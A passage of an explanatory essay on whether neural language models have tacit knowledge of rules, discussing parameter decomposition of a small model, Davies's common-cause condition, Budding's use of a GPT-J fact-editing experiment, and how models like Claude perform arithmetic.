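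Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the method divided about 28 million of these weights into 38,912 pieces. In one example, a piece that responds to forms of verbs such as "is" works with others to detect the word "it" followed by such a verb. This helps the model handle sentences in which "it" doesn't refer to anything, as in "it is raining". The researchers also edited some of the pieces by hand, which changed how the model predicts words for emotions.

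*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) offers the most direct way so far of describing a network's built-in know-how. It describes each piece of the network by what it reads, when it is active and what it writes. The description mentions inputs, but it also states a rule, and researchers can use it to predict what will happen if they remove the piece. The know-how remains tacit in Dennett's sense, because no part of the network reads the description or anything equivalent to it.

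As the small layer shows, which pieces count as the network's mechanisms also depends on the inputs it usually gets. Two researchers studying the same weights with different collections of text could divide the network differently, much as two autoencoders can find different features. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that one must first accept that networks outside toy examples have true mechanisms.

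A model of 67 million weights is tiny by current standards, so there are doubts about whether the method scales. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also reports that Chris Olah and colleagues question the method's basic assumption, that a network's mechanisms simply add up in its weights. The behaviours that Bushnaq and colleagues analyse in detail concern pronouns, brackets and grammar, so the method has yet to settle how a language model adds numbers.

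### Whether a network can have tacit knowledge of a rule

Martin Davies holds that tacit knowledge of a rule requires a single cause behind all the transitions that fit the rule. In 1990, he argued that typical neural networks don't meet this condition. According to *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, he reasoned that one mechanism can handle every input about coffee only if those inputs share a physical property that engages it. In a symbol system, that property is the shape of the symbol for coffee, which is the same in every expression. In a network, "coffee" produces one pattern of activations in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". If the patterns for "coffee" have no property in common, nothing guarantees that the same mechanism will handle them all.

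Céline Budding replies in that 2025 paper that the patterns need not share an identical property. Language models give words with similar meanings similar activations, and this may be enough for the model to process them along the same path. As evidence, Budding uses a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues altered the weights of one layer of the model GPT-J so that it would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The model then usually gave answers that fitted the new location when the question was worded differently, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. One part of the network therefore seemed to affect how the model handled many different sentences about the Eiffel Tower.

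Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that similar edits work about as well in other layers, including ones where the earlier tests had not located the fact. Another problem is that Meng and colleagues inserted a new association, which could override ten separate old ones as easily as one. Gareth Evans's test of loss would be more informative. Researchers would remove something and see whether the model lost all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower's location together.

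The arithmetic results count against Davies's general argument. On the clock with ten digits, 6, 36 and 96 are all at 216°. To the extent that the helix fits, the activations for these numbers therefore share a component that later layers can read regardless of the other digits. This is nearly the shared property that Davies thought networks lacked. It is also a better basis for the rule about last digits than the similarity Budding relies on, because 36 is closer to 37 than to 96, but the rule requires different answers for 36 and 37.

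Claude's feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also looks like a common cause. With numbers below 100, there are 100 sums in which the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and the feature could contribute to the last digit of each answer. Anthropic also found it active outside ordinary sums, such as when the model had to supply the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal that first appeared in 1960. The model could find the year by adding 36 to 1959. By Davies's condition, the model would have tacit knowledge of one fact about last digits.

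On Davies's account, tacit knowledge of addition requires a single state behind all the sums. If Nikankin and colleagues are right, the models they studied have no such state, and Davies would have to say that they conform to the rules of addition through many smaller pieces of knowledge. If the models add angles with one mechanism, as Kantamneni and Tegmark's results suggest but do not prove, they come much closer to having tacit knowledge of addition.

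Damaging parts of the network could help decide between these possibilities, as cutting the carry wires does in the pocket calculator. If Claude has a separate connection for each pair of last digits, disabling the one for 6 and 9 should cause errors in 36 + 59 and 16 + 29 but not in 36 + 58. If it has one mechanism for adding angles on the clock with ten digits, damaging that mechanism should produce wrong last digits in all kinds of sums, though the answers should still be about the right size.
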